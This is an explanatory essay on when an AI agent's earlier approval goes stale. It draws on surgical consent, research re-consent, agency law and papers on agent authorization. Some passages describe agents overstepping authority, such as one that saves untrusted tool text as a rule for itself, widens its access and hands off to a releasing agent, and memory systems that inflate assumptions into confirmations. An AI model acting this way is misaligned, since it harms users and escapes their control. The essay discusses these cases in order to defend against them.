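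*Mortality and pulmonary complications in patients undergoing surgery with perioperative SARS-CoV-2 infection* (COVIDSurg Collaborative, 2020) provided some of the first large-scale figures. It covered 1,128 patients who had surgery at 235 hospitals in 24 countries between January and March 2020. Doctors had diagnosed each of them with COVID-19 between 7 days before the operation and 30 days after it. Within 30 days of surgery, 23.8% had died. The rate was 25.6% after emergency surgery and 18.9% after elective (scheduled) surgery. About half of the patients developed serious lung problems, and 38% of those died.

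The study included only infected patients, so these figures don't give the risk to a patient deciding whether to have an operation. Suppose a patient had a 1% chance of catching the virus around the time of elective surgery. The risk of death would then be about 0.19% (1% × 18.9%), or 1 in 530, and some of those patients would have died even without the virus. Testing was also patchy in early 2020, so hospitals may have missed mild infections, which would make the death rate look higher than it was.

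The researchers had no uninfected patients from the same months to compare with, so they relied on studies from before the pandemic. A smaller study by Knisely and colleagues did have a comparison group. The review *Safe Surgery During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that in that study, 16.7% of infected patients died after urgent or emergency surgery, compared with 1.4% of uninfected patients. Infected patients may have been sicker to begin with, but that is unlikely to explain all of the twelvefold difference. Another review, *When to operate after SARS-CoV-2 infection?*, points out that the early studies cover only a short period in 2020. A surgeon still quoting them two years later would have been giving patients an outdated estimate of the risk.

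In *How should surgeons obtain consent during the covid-19 pandemic?*, Sokol (2020) called it "ethically and legally troubling" for surgeons not to raise the risks of COVID-19. He wanted them to discuss waiting as an alternative, though he recognised that delay is also dangerous for many patients. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Consent to Treatment While COVID-19 Is Present in Society* applied the *Montgomery* test. It told surgeons to discuss the chance of catching the virus in hospital, the danger of operating on someone who had it, and possible shortages of intensive care beds. Because nobody could estimate the chance of infection accurately, surgeons also had to be open about what they didn't know.

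Under the same guidance, patients had at least 48 hours to decide. When they arrived for the operation, the surgeon was to ask whether anything had changed and whether they still wanted to go ahead. If there had been a long delay, the surgeon signed the form to confirm the consent, but the patient did not need to sign again.

*Consent and Pre-Operative Assessment for ENT surgery*, from the FSSA, a federation of British surgical associations, set out a more detailed procedure for ear, nose and throat waiting lists. Hospitals were to delay any operation that could safely wait. For the rest, staff were to search each patient's records for newly recognised risk factors, such as diabetes or lung disease. If the risk now outweighed the benefit, the hospital could postpone the operation by letter. If not, someone had to contact the patient, explain the new risks and ask whether they still wanted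 the surgery.

A hospital could therefore postpone an operation without the patient's agreement but had to speak to the patient before going ahead. Similarly, an agent can hold off buying a ticket while it asks the user. It can also do some research first, as the hospital staff did with the records. Telling the user "there may be a strike on the day you fly home, and this fare is refundable" is more useful than mentioning only the possible strike.

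### Telling people and asking them again

A medical study can last for years, and researchers often learn about new risks along the way. In the United States, the Common Rule governs most federally funded research on people. Section 46.116(c)(5), as quoted in NIH's *Communicating New Information to Currently Enrolled Research Subjects* (2026), requires that, when appropriate, participants be told that researchers will inform them of "significant new findings" that may relate to their willingness to continue. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) also requires records of the findings that participants receive.

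The rule doesn't mention re-consent. An advisory committee to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) addressed this in 2020. Its recommendations distinguish between giving people new findings and asking them to review their consent and confirm that they want to continue. HHS's *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Subjects* lists the committee's examples of news that participants should receive, including a new risk, a known risk that turns out to be more frequent or more serious, a smaller expected benefit, a data breach and a new alternative treatment.

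In one trial run by the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, about 16,600 women took either combined hormone pills or a placebo. In 2000 and again in 2001, the researchers told participants that they had seen more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among women taking hormones. Each woman could decide whether to stay. The researchers continued the trial because they didn't yet know whether the benefits outweighed the risks. They stopped it in 2002 after concluding that the risks were greater.

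Institutions disagree about when telling participants is enough. The University of Rochester's *Re-Consent* requires re-consent whenever new information could affect a participant's willingness to continue, but it counts simply giving people the information as a form of re-consent. According to the University of Kentucky's *Communicating New Information to Previously Enrolled Participants* (2025), researchers must report new risks to the ethics committee that oversees the study. Relias Media's *‘Re-Consent’ a Gray Area for IRBs* reports that sponsors often send a revised consent form and recommend re-consenting everyone enrolled.

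A good reason to ask is that a letter may go unread, and a participant who says nothing may not have decided anything. But asking everyone also has drawbacks. People may have to travel to a clinic to go through a long form with one new paragraph, and a study can lose participants who would happily have continued but never replied. Someone who has already finished the treatment may have nothing left to decide, but may still need to know about the new risk for the sake of their health.

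The committee suggested matching the procedure to the importance of the news. HHS's *Additional Information Scenarios and Suggested Options* sorts changes by how likely they are to affect someone's willingness to take part. The middle column below gives its suggestions for people already enrolled in a study that is still recruiting, when the news isn't urgent. The last column gives a rough equivalent for an AI agent.

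| Effect on willingness to take part | What existing participants get | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to change it | A conversation, which staff record | Mention the change in its next report |
| Some possibility of changing it | An information sheet to sign | Send a short message about the change and wait for a yes |
| Likely to change it | A full consent form | Describe the whole task again and ask for a new approval |

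The strike probably belongs in the middle row. The first row is useful because it lets the agent be open about small changes without interrupting anyone.

### What makes a new risk matter

Suppose a developer asks an agent to wipe a test database every night so that the next morning's tests start clean. This standing approval works well for weeks. Then a colleague who urgently needs somewhere to store new customer orders connects the live website to the same database. That night, the command and the database's name are unchanged, but the command would now delete real orders.

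The probability of harm is easy to judge here because the orders will certainly disappear. More often, the agent will face a small chance of something serious and should weigh that chance together with the severity. Even a 1 in 530 risk of death, as in the surgical example, would matter to most patients, but the agent would not need to send a message about a 1 in 530 chance of a late flight.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. If the company backs up the database every hour, the colleague might lose a few orders and part of the evening, but without a backup the orders are gone. A task can also pass the point where it can be safely reversed. Montgomery could have chosen a caesarean at any time before labour, but once the baby's shoulder was stuck, every option was dangerous. An agent should therefore raise a risk while the user still has a real choice, even if the harm is not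 imminent.

Medical consent is a less reliable guide when someone other than the principal would bear the harm. A patient accepts a risk to their own body, whereas the developer would be accepting a risk to customers and a colleague who haven't agreed to it. If the agent asks only the developer, who may not know that the colleague is using the database, it could get a quick "yes, as usual". The agent needs to tell the developer that the database now holds live orders, and the colleague or whoever is responsible for the orders should have a say before the agent deletes anything.

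New people can become involved in a task without any technical change. Suppose a manager has approved a weekly email of staff sickness figures to a list of four department heads, and someone adds an outside contractor to the list. The report and the address are the same, but the staff now face a privacy risk the manager never considered, so the agent should hold back the contractor's copy and ask the manager.

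The remaining factor is whether the person has already accepted this kind of risk. The developer had accepted the loss of test data, which is meant to be disposable, but not the loss of orders. Someone who chooses a cheap flight with a tight connection has accepted that they might miss it, so the agent needn't warn them every time the first flight runs ten minutes late. But accepting a kind of risk doesn't mean accepting any amount of it, which is why the HHS list includes known risks that have become more frequent or more serious.

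A general warning also does little to show that someone has accepted a specific risk. McLellan had told Montgomery that difficulties might arise during the birth, but the court still held that McLellan should have described the specific danger. Similarly, a notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't show that a user has accepted the risk of losing their customers' orders.

The second part of the *Montgomery* test, about what matters to the particular patient, requires more of an agent that can read the user's calendar than of a doctor who sees a patient a few times. If the calendar shows the user is due in court the morning after the flight home, the agent should realise that the strike matters much more to this user than to most travellers. It should wait for an answer instead of just mentioning the strike in its next report.

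### When the agent itself has changed

The Royal College's list of things to tell patients includes the names of the clinicians who will treat them, and some patients care about who operates as well as what the operation is. An AI agent can similarly change between an approval and an action. The company that runs it may replace the model, someone may connect a new tool, or the agent may save something in its memory that affects how it behaves later. Jenkins and colleagues list several open questions about this, including who may suspend an approval after an agent changes and what evidence would justify restoring it.

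Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe a coding agent that a user authorised to find out why a test is failing. The agent later saves text from an untrusted tool as a rule for itself, replaces a test that ran on the user's computer with one that uses the internet, and hands the next stage to a second agent that releases software. If the original permission stays in force, the changed agent inherits access that the user gave to an earlier version.

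In their solution, a user who grants permission also sets a ceiling, *B*, on the effects the agent may have. If the system later proposes a new set of permissions, *P*, it activates only *P* ∩ *B*, the part of *P* that lies within the ceiling. The system can narrow the agent's permissions freely but needs specified evidence to widen them, and only the user can raise the ceiling. A good record doesn't raise it, because the agent may have produced that record itself.

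The permission also lists the kinds of change after which it stays valid. If any other kind of change occurs, the system suspends the permission before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is below the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang distinguish changes to the agent's model, instructions or memory, to its tools, to the other agents it uses, to the stage of the task, to the outside material that influences the agent, and to the safeguards around it. None of these automatically requires a new approval. For example, a user could decide in advance that the permission stays valid after a minor model update but not after the agent gets a new payment tool.

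A change in the stage of a task is easy to miss because the agent can stay the same. The same model with the same tools may move from testing a program to releasing it to customers, where the consequences of a mistake are much greater. A system that only compared versions of the agent would not detect this change.

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the agent can't push its effects above the ceilings users have set. The proof assumes that an outside monitor the agent can't control checks every protected action and never underestimates its effects. The proof doesn't show that an action below the ceiling is what the user wants. The proposal is a formal model without experiments, so nobody knows how often it would suspend an agent over a harmless update.

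Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, proposes a stricter rule for a related problem. When one agent uses another company's agent, it often has to accept that company's terms, and the "consent" in this design is the first agent's acceptance of them. It is not a person's approval of an action. Three events trigger re-consent:

- The company publishes a new version of its terms.
- The capabilities of the agent that accepted the terms change.
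- The agent starts working for a different person.

The system detects changes in an agent's capabilities by computing a fingerprint from its model, its list of tools and settings such as its standing instructions. If the fingerprint differs from the one on record, the agent must read the terms again before it continues, because a new model might interpret a clause differently from the model that accepted it. A company can choose which changes end an acceptance, so a bank might require new consent after any change, while a weather service might require it only when the terms change.

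These triggers need some adjustment before they can apply to a person's approval. A change of principal is the clearest case. If an employee leaves and a successor takes over their account, "book my flights to all of this year's conferences" was the employee's instruction, and the successor should have to give their own. The capability trigger is too sensitive, because even a tiny edit to the agent's instructions changes the fingerprint. Kadaboina leaves open which changes should count as material. The trigger can also miss changes, because the fingerprint doesn't cover the agent's memory and the agent reports the fingerprint without any independent check.

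Kadaboina tested the design with software that explored every possible sequence of events within small limits, such as three new versions of the terms and two changes in capabilities. The software found no way for an agent to keep using a service after its capabilities had changed without consenting again. Kadaboina also demonstrated the design with two agents but did not study users. The only evidence about people comes from Kadaboina's earlier work at a consumer technology company, which made users accept each new version of its terms. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. Principals would probably respond the same way if their agents passed every trigger on to them.

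A third design tries to avoid many of these requests by adjusting the agent's permissions automatically. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to evidence that it can be trusted under current conditions. Suppose tests have shown that a trading agent performs well in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, those tests no longer apply, so the system might lower the agent's trading limit or restrict it to making recommendations. The system can restore the agent's authority when there is suitable evidence again, but never beyond the ceiling the principal has set.

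Shajari's system also numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the agent places an order in a queue under version 41 and its limit falls before the order goes out, the version becomes 42 and the system rejects the order. This matters because an approval can go out of date in the few seconds between an agent's decision to act and the action taking effect. Shajari tested the system only in simulated trading. The tests show that the mechanism can work, but not whether principals would agree with its decisions.

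All three designs can respond to a change, but none of this work shows which changes people care about. Until there is such evidence, the *Montgomery* test is a reasonable substitute. Under that test, a change matters if a reasonable principal, or this particular one, would attach significance to it. Most people who use an AI service know that the company updates it, so a routine update usually needs no more than a note. A new tool that lets the agent spend money is different, because a mistake that would earlier have led to a bad suggestion could now cost the user money. The agent also shouldn't be the only judge of whether its update matters, since the update may have changed its judgment. The company that makes the update can test the new version and tell users what has changed.

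Suppose the company replaces the agent's model on Wednesday night. Monday's instruction to book the Lisbon flight still applies, because the user approved a particular kind of ticket and it makes little difference which model buys it. But if the user has also given the agent standing approval to delete unimportant emails, they are relying on its judgment of which ones are unimportant. After the update, the agent could list the first batch it would delete and let the user check the list before deleting anything.

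## When time has passed

Suppose it is Friday, the conference is still in Lisbon, the fare is still $420 and no strike is planned. As far as the agent can tell, only the date has changed since Monday. Few people would mind if the agent bought the ticket now, but most would mind if it relied on the same instruction a year later.

Often, time matters only because it makes other changes more likely. Within a year the user may have changed jobs or lost interest, and the agent may not know. But an approval can also have an implied time limit. Someone who says "book me a flight" usually expects a ticket within a day or two, so a purchase many months later was arguably never part of what they approved. People also forget what they have approved, and then they can't withdraw it.

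### A reasonable time

Under § 105 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, if nobody has specified how long an agent's authority lasts, it ends after a reasonable time. A Connecticut appeals court applied this rule in *Beaucar v. Bristol Federal Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1969). In January 1966 Hubert Pons, who was 84 and in hospital with pneumonia, signed a power of attorney that named his niece, Dorothy Beaucar, as his agent. That November she took a copy to two banks and tried to withdraw a total of about $12,600 from his accounts. Neither bank paid, and Pons died fifteen days later. His executor sued both banks and lost.

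The main reason was that Pons had been too confused in January to give anyone authority. But the court also accepted the banks' argument that any authority would have ended by November, because nine months was an unreasonable delay. It took its test from the official comment on § 105, which gives no number of days. A reasonable time depends on the nature of the act, how formal the authorisation was, and how likely the principal's purposes are to change. By that test, a chat message asking an agent to buy some shares might remain valid for an hour, while a signed instruction to renew a company's web address every year might last a decade.

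Under a 1958 Kansas decision quoted in USLegal's *Duration and Termination of Agency*, courts presume that an agency relationship continues unless there is evidence that it has ended or too much time has passed. Anyone who says it has ended must prove it. Courts need this presumption because they must decide a case even when there is little evidence, whereas an AI agent can usually ask whether an approval still holds.

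The current Restatement has no separate section on the passage of time. In § 3.06, the American Law Institute lists the ways authority can end, including death, revocation, agreement and changed circumstances. A long delay therefore has to count as a changed circumstance under § 3.09. This seems better than a separate rule for delay, because nine months means something very different for a plane ticket than for a web address.

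Many American states have adopted the opposite rule for powers of attorney. Under the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a model statute, an agent's authority continues "notwithstanding a lapse of time" unless the document provides otherwise. According to the official comment, a power of attorney does not become "stale". The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5-502* sets a similar rule for powers that survive the principal's incapacity. Connecticut changed its law in 2015, as the Connecticut General Assembly's *PA 15-240* explains. The nine months that Dorothy Beaucar's power of attorney spent in a metal box would no longer be a reason to deny her authority there, but her uncle's confusion still would be.

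The model statute assumes that most people want a power of attorney to keep working if they lose the capacity to make decisions. That may happen decades after they sign it, when they can no longer sign another, so an automatic expiry would defeat the document's purpose. The user who wants a flight to Lisbon can confirm their instruction by answering a message, so there is much less reason to let it run indefinitely.

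### Expiry dates in medicine and data protection

In hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a signed consent form is valid for 60 calendar days under the current federal regulation, eCFR's *Informed consent and advance directives*. The VA requires a signature for procedures such as those that involve sedation or anaesthesia, or that carry a significant risk of complications. A 2006 rule, *Medical: Informed Consent*, doubled the period from 30 days. Patients presumably had not started changing their minds more slowly, and any such limit is partly a matter of administrative convenience.

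Two other parts of the VA's rule make the exact 60-day limit less important. If a patient has agreed to a plan with several treatments, staff don't have to repeat the consent process after 60 days as long as the plan goes ahead as expected. And if the patient's condition changes in a way that might alter the decision, the practitioner must start a new consent process, even if the form is only a week old.

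The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them in *Decision making and consent* to review a patient's decision immediately before treatment. It sets no fixed period after which consent expires. The review is particularly important if significant time has passed, the patient's condition or the treatment has changed, there is new information about risks, or a colleague had the original discussion. Similarly, an AI agent often takes over a task from another agent and has only a summary of what the user said.

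Under European data protection law, some consent may have to last for years, such as a customer's permission to use their email address for marketing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no time limit. How long consent lasts depends on the context, what the person originally agreed to and what they would expect. If a company considerably changes what it does with the data, the old consent is no longer valid and the company must ask again. Regulators also recommend refreshing consent at appropriate intervals even if nothing has changed, so that people remain aware of how a company is using their data and how to object. People can forget this information even when circumstances stay the same, so checking only for changed circumstances would miss the problem.

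### How stable people's choices are

The age of an approval would be a good guide to whether it still held if people's wishes tended to fade steadily with time. The best evidence comes from researchers repeatedly asking seriously ill patients what care they want near the end of life. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point.

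Time predicted these changes surprisingly badly. Among the 15 studies of good quality, each extra round of questions was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed, while the total length of the study made no detectable difference. The share rose with extra rounds partly because the reviewers counted anyone who changed even once, and a patient who wavers is more likely to be counted over seven interviews than over two. The result for the gap between interviews was also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

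Changes in health, mood and understanding of the illness were better predictors. Murali and colleagues mention one study in which researchers questioned terminally ill patients every 12 hours and found that their will to live fluctuated with health and emotions. In another study, patients were questioned only twice in six years, and fewer than a quarter had changed their goals. Asking more often will therefore reveal more changes of mind, but some will reflect passing moods.

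Stability also depends on what people are asked about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks, starting with 82 and ending with 64. Among those who rated a goal's importance at every interview, 86% gave stable ratings for being comfortable and 61% for extending life. The true figures may be lower, since the people who dropped out could well have had the largest changes in health. Even so, a single expiry period would have suited one of these preferences much better than the other.

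We can't infer much about someone buying a plane ticket from people facing death, but studies of software users also suggest that elapsed time isn't the only factor. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) logged 96 million requests for sensitive data on the phones of 203 people over about six weeks. Whether people wanted to allow a request depended partly on whether they could see the app making it. Similarly, what a user approves while watching an agent work may be a poor guide to what they would allow overnight.

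*Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) studied a tool for people who wanted to spend less time on certain websites. Users chose how strict the tool was and when it would ask them again. They tended to choose weaker settings over time while expecting to return to stricter ones soon. For 44% of users, the most common choice was to be asked again at the next visit, and among the 349 who made at least ten choices, this preference didn't weaken. Some people evidently don't mind frequent questions, although choosing "ask me next time" can also be a way to put off a decision.

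### A simple model

None of these studies spent weeks or months following approvals given to AI agents, so the rates below are only illustrations. They show why two weeks can matter a lot for one approval and hardly at all for another.

Suppose that relevant changes, meaning changes that would end the approval, arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ per day. Divide a period of t days into n short intervals. The chance of no change in any one interval is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance of no change in all of them is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

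P(no relevant change after t days) = e^(−λt).

If λ is 0.05, a relevant change happens every 20 days on average, and the chance that none has happened after 14 days is about 50%. If λ is 0.001, the average wait is 1,000 days and the chance is about 99%. An agent that wanted to be at least 90% sure that nothing relevant had changed could rely on an approval for about two days in the first case and 105 days in the second.

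The agent can improve these odds by looking for changes. Suppose λ is 0.05 per day and four-fifths of the relevant changes would show up on the airline's website, on the organisers' page or in the user's calendar. If the agent checks all of these after 14 days and finds nothing, only the remaining fifth could have been missed, and those changes occur at a rate of 0.01 per day. The chance that the approval is still sound rises from 50% to about 87%. Elapsed time therefore matters mainly because of changes the agent can't check for, such as the user losing interest in the trip.

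The rate is often not constant. If a user asks for a present for a party on Saturday, the approval is about as good on Friday as on Monday, but it no longer applies on Sunday. Some rates vary with the season. The details of a beach holiday may stay the same all winter and change every week in spring. In that case, the agent should replace λt with the sum of the daily rates.

A scheduled decision causes a sudden drop in the chance that an earlier approval is still sound. Suppose the organisers say on Monday that they will decide by Wednesday evening whether to hold the conference online, and there is a 30% chance that they will. The approval is almost certainly sound on Tuesday, but by Wednesday night the chance has fallen to 70%, and it stays there until the agent reads the announcement. An agent that spread the risk evenly over the week would overestimate it on Tuesday and underestimate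 it on Thursday.

The model also treats every change as sudden and permanent. But the patients' moods came and went, and the website users relaxed their settings gradually, so there was no single event an agent could have noticed.

Finally, the agent rarely knows λ. Suppose λ is 0.05 for half of all approvals and 0.001 for the other half, and the agent can't tell which is which. After 60 days, about half of all the approvals are still sound, and 95% of those have the lower rate. An old approval that the user has recently confirmed can therefore be safer to rely on than a new one. But the agent has to know that the old approval is still sound, and the user's silence doesn't establish that.

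### Fixed expiry or judgment

The same model gives a rough estimate of how well a fixed expiry works. Suppose λ is 0.05 and every approval expires after 14 days. About half are still sound when they expire, so the user has to renew them unnecessarily. The other half stopped being sound almost eight days earlier on average, and an agent that checked only the date would have kept using them. If λ is 0.001, about 70 sound approvals expire for every unsound one.

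But an expiry date is easy to check. A bank or an auditor can see whether an approval has expired without knowing anything about the user's plans, and software can enforce the limit, as with the shutdown timer in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec. A limit of "a reasonable time" doesn't protect against an agent that counts three weeks as reasonable because that lets it finish its task. AI agents are also poor at judging how much time has passed, which is another reason to have ordinary software track it.

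Short expiry periods produce more questions, and people may stop reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash, a permission system for AI agents that use outside tools, on 16 people. Before the test, only three of them said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the requests. ConLeash lets users approve actions within a boundary and asks again only when an action would cross it. It reused earlier consent for 41.9% of the agent's actions, and 15 of the 16 people preferred it to the ordinary system. The study was small and didn't test how old consent can be before reusing it becomes unsafe, but it suggests that asking again only when the action is different annoys people less than asking again about everything.

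These methods work best together. The agent can check for changes before each action, as the GMC expects of doctors, and an expiry date can cover forgotten approvals and changes that nobody noticed. Approval should expire sooner if relevant changes are frequent or hard to detect, or if a mistake would be serious. A month might be too long for permission to trade shares and needlessly short for permission to file receipts.

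An agent should not treat an expired approval as renewed just because the user hasn't complained. According to USLegal, a court will presume that a one-year agency contract has been renewed for another year if it runs out and both sides carry on as before. But two businesses that carry on this way both know they are still working together, while a user may not yet have noticed that an agent is still buying things after the end date.

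### Lisbon after two hours, three days and three weeks

Suppose the conference is two months away and the user told the agent only to book the flight. The table uses a rate of 0.05 for all relevant changes and 0.01 for those the agent can't detect.

| Time since the instruction | Chance the approval is sound, without checking | Chance after a check finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 99.6% | 99.9% |
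| Three days | 86% | 97% |
| Three weeks | 35% | 81% |

After two hours, the agent should check the fare, as it would for any purchase, and buy the ticket. Asking again would only irritate the user, who has just answered. But if the organisers were due to make an announcement during those two hours, the agent should read it first.

After three days, there is roughly a one in seven chance that something important has changed, so it would be careless for the agent to buy without checking. The check takes seconds, and if the fare, the conference page and the user's recent messages about the trip show no change, the agent should go ahead. The same applies on Friday, a day later, so the passage of time alone is no reason to stop on either day.

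After three weeks, the agent should ask, even if its check finds nothing. The exact figure of 81% means little because the rates are invented, but there are other reasons to doubt the approval. The user expected a ticket within a day or so. They may assume that the agent bought it weeks ago, or they may have given up and booked with another airline through an account the agent can't see. If they did, buying now would leave them paying for two tickets to Lisbon. The factors in § 105 also favour asking, since this was an informal request for a single purchase that people normally make quickly.

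The answer is different if the user said on Monday, "Buy it when the fare drops below $400, any time in the next month." The user has then already agreed to a three-week wait. If the fare falls to $390 on day 21, the agent should check that the conference is still on and that no other ticket has appeared in the user's calendar, and then buy. Three weeks matters even less if the user gave a standing approval such as "book my flights to all of this year's conferences". That approval lasts until December 31, and like the VA patient partway through a course of treatment, the user doesn't need to approve each flight again while the plan goes ahead as expected.

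## How an agent can notice that something has changed

On Friday the agent can check the fare, the conference page and the user's messages in seconds, but only if it knows to check them. An agent that remembers only "book a flight to Lisbon" has no particular reason to open the organisers' website. If it came across their announcement while doing something else, it might not connect the news with the ticket.

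When the user approves the purchase, the agent can write down the facts that the approval depends on. It can then watch those facts while it waits and check them again just before it pays. It can also compare the ticket it is about to buy with the one the user approved, because its own plan may have changed even if the facts haven't.

### A record for the Lisbon booking

The record begins with the user's exact words, "Book me a flight to Lisbon for the conference," and the time they sent them, 10 a.m. on Monday. Next come the terms of the approval. It covers one return ticket and ends when the agent buys the ticket or after two weeks, whichever comes first. The user saw a fare of $420 and set no limit. The facts are listed below that.

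| Fact | How the agent knows it | Where to look | When to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conference will take place in person in Lisbon | The user's request | Organisers' website and emails | Every day and just before paying |
| It runs on the dates the agent is booking for | Organisers' website | Organisers' website and emails | Every day and just before paying |
| The user still plans to attend | Assumed | Calendar, messages about the trip | Just before paying |
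| The user has no other ticket | Assumed | Calendar, booking confirmations | Just before paying |
| The ticket costs about $420 | The screen the user saw | The airline's booking page | At the moment of paying |
| Both flights are likely to run | Assumed | Airline and airport notices | Just before paying |

OpenAI's scope record and AP2's mandates set limits on a purchase, and this record adds the reasons for the purchase. If the conference moves online, the first fact in the table becomes false. The software that runs the checks must be able to read the organisers' page, unlike Anthropic's permission classifier, which doesn't see what the agent's tools return.

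Somebody still has to think of the right facts on Monday, and a written scope had the same weakness. An agent is better placed to do this than a busy user. It can go through the instruction phrase by phrase and work out what would make each part pointless. For the phrase "for the conference", it would list the venue and the dates. It can also show the user the list. If the user replies that they want to see a friend in Lisbon whatever happens to the conference, the agent can drop the first fact.

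The agent will miss some facts however many it lists, and listing two hundred would produce false alarms. A fact belongs in the record if it could change before the purchase, the change would matter to the user, and the agent can look it up. The agent can't look up whether the user is still enthusiastic about the trip, so the record also needs an end date. A short list also gives the agent a reason to read messages about the trip but not the rest of the inbox.

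The second column keeps the agent from mistaking its own guesses for the user's instructions. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this mistake can arise when a memory system condenses an agent's notes. The system keeps a claim but drops the restrictions that came with its source, so the claim seems to carry more authority than it should. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The resulting unauthorised actions stopped when researchers labelled each memory with its authority. In the Lisbon record, "assumed: no other ticket" must not turn into "user confirmed: no other ticket" by Friday.

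Watching the facts and checking them at the end are both worth doing. An agent that watches can tell the user on Wednesday that the conference has moved, which leaves them more time to change other plans. The check before payment catches whatever the agent missed, such as an announcement that went to the spam folder.

Neither would reveal a change in the agent's own plan. Suppose the direct flight sells out on Thursday and the agent switches to one that stops in Madrid. All the listed facts may still be true, but the ticket is different. The agent should compare the new ticket with Monday's words and screen, because several small switches can add up, just as small price rises can. Ordinary software can compare the dates, airports, price and payment card, but a person or a model has to judge whether this user would mind the stop.

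### An older theory of when to reconsider

Computer scientists were working on this problem decades before language models. They took much of their approach from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated intentions as partial plans that an agent commits to carrying out. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned some of Bratman's ideas into formal logic that could serve as a specification for artificial agents. They specified how committed an agent is to a goal by stating when the agent can drop it.

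Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) summarises two ways an agent can be committed to a goal. A "fanatically" committed agent keeps the goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with a "relativized" commitment may also drop the goal when it believes that some other specified condition holds, such as that the reason for the goal no longer applies.

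The fanatical agent tries to get the user a ticket to Lisbon until it believes that the user has one or that getting one is impossible. If it learns that the conference isn't in Lisbon, it still buys the ticket on Friday, because there are still seats. An agent whose commitment depends on the conference being in Lisbon also stops if it comes to believe that the conference isn't there, so it doesn't buy the ticket. The first two rows of the approval record list such conditions.

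This is close to the agency rule in § 3.09, except that here the designer chooses *q*, whereas § 3.09 refers the agent to what the principal would want. The theory also depends on what the agent believes. An agent that hasn't opened the organisers' email still believes *q* and will buy the ticket, so it needs a rule about how often to check for new information.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied such rules in 1991 in a simulation called Tileworld. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and vanish. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering it, and cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff also varied how fast the world changed. People usually cite them for finding that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly and cautious agents did better when it changed quickly.

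Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, a replication in a more complicated Tileworld, had somewhat different results. It tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it perceived. The most committed agent did better on average at every speed, although the difference at the slowest and fastest speeds could have been due to chance. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, then shrank.

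Pollack's explanation is that, as the world changes faster, an agent loses more by reconsidering its plans and also more by ignoring new options. In a slow world, there are few new options and plenty of time to think, so the agent loses little by reconsidering. As the world speeds up, reconsidering takes time the agent needs for its tasks, so it does better by sticking to its plans. But in a very fast world, the agent can complete only a few of its tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good new opportunity.

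These results are now mainly of historical interest, because an agent booking a flight faces different constraints. In Tileworld, the world changes while the agent thinks, and the agent scores points for filling holes, not for respecting anyone's wishes. An AI agent can read the organisers' page in a second or two, and the purchase can nearly always wait that long. But the agent has to use the user's attention sparingly. It can therefore check as often as the most cautious Tileworld agent and interrupt the user only when it finds that something has changed.

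Pollack's committed agents ignored new options that conflicted with their plans unless an option was important enough to trigger an override the designer had defined in advance. The facts in the approval record can define a similar override. The agent continues with the booking despite other news, but stops to reconsider when one of those facts changes.

### Between the last check and the payment

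Something can change before the payment goes through, however late the agent makes its last check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which a program confirms that something is true, assumes it stays true, and acts after it has changed.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the problem in AI agents. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 everyday tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Each takes at least two steps, and the researchers judged that 56 of them could go wrong in this way. They then tried three remedies on an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

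- **Rewriting the request.** A model rewords the user's request so that the agent confirms the facts immediately before it acts, or does both in one step. This reduced the number of plans with a flaw only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were already so explicit that there was little to reword.
- **Monitoring the steps.** Software keeps a list of risky pairs of steps, in which the second relies on what the first found, and halts the agent when it is about to complete one. It caught 25% of the flawed sequences in the benchmark's model solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. It judged the steps only from descriptions of the tools, without knowing what the user had asked for.
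- **Fusing two tools into one.** The check and the action become a single operation, so the agent doesn't stop to think in between. In the messaging tasks, this shortened the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks was run once, that is a fall from about eight runs to five, which could easily be chance. The shorter gap is the more convincing result.

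For the conference, though, a gap of a second or two hardly matters. At the decay model's illustrative rate of 0.05 relevant changes a day, the chance of a change during a two-second gap is about 1 in 860,000. If the agent checks the organisers' page at 9 a.m. and pays at 5 p.m., the chance is about 1 in 60. Checking just before paying therefore gives nearly all the benefit. Combining the check and the payment into a single step would add very little, and it would be difficult because the organisers and the airline run separate systems.

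Fares and seats can change much faster, but the airline's system can check them and complete the sale in one step. The agent sends an order to buy at $420 or less, and the system rejects it if the fare is now above that. The same approach would have protected the developer whose test database came to hold real customer orders. The nightly command would have wiped the database only if it was still labeled "test", and the colleague would have had to remove that label before connecting the live website.

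### Whether models look again after a delay

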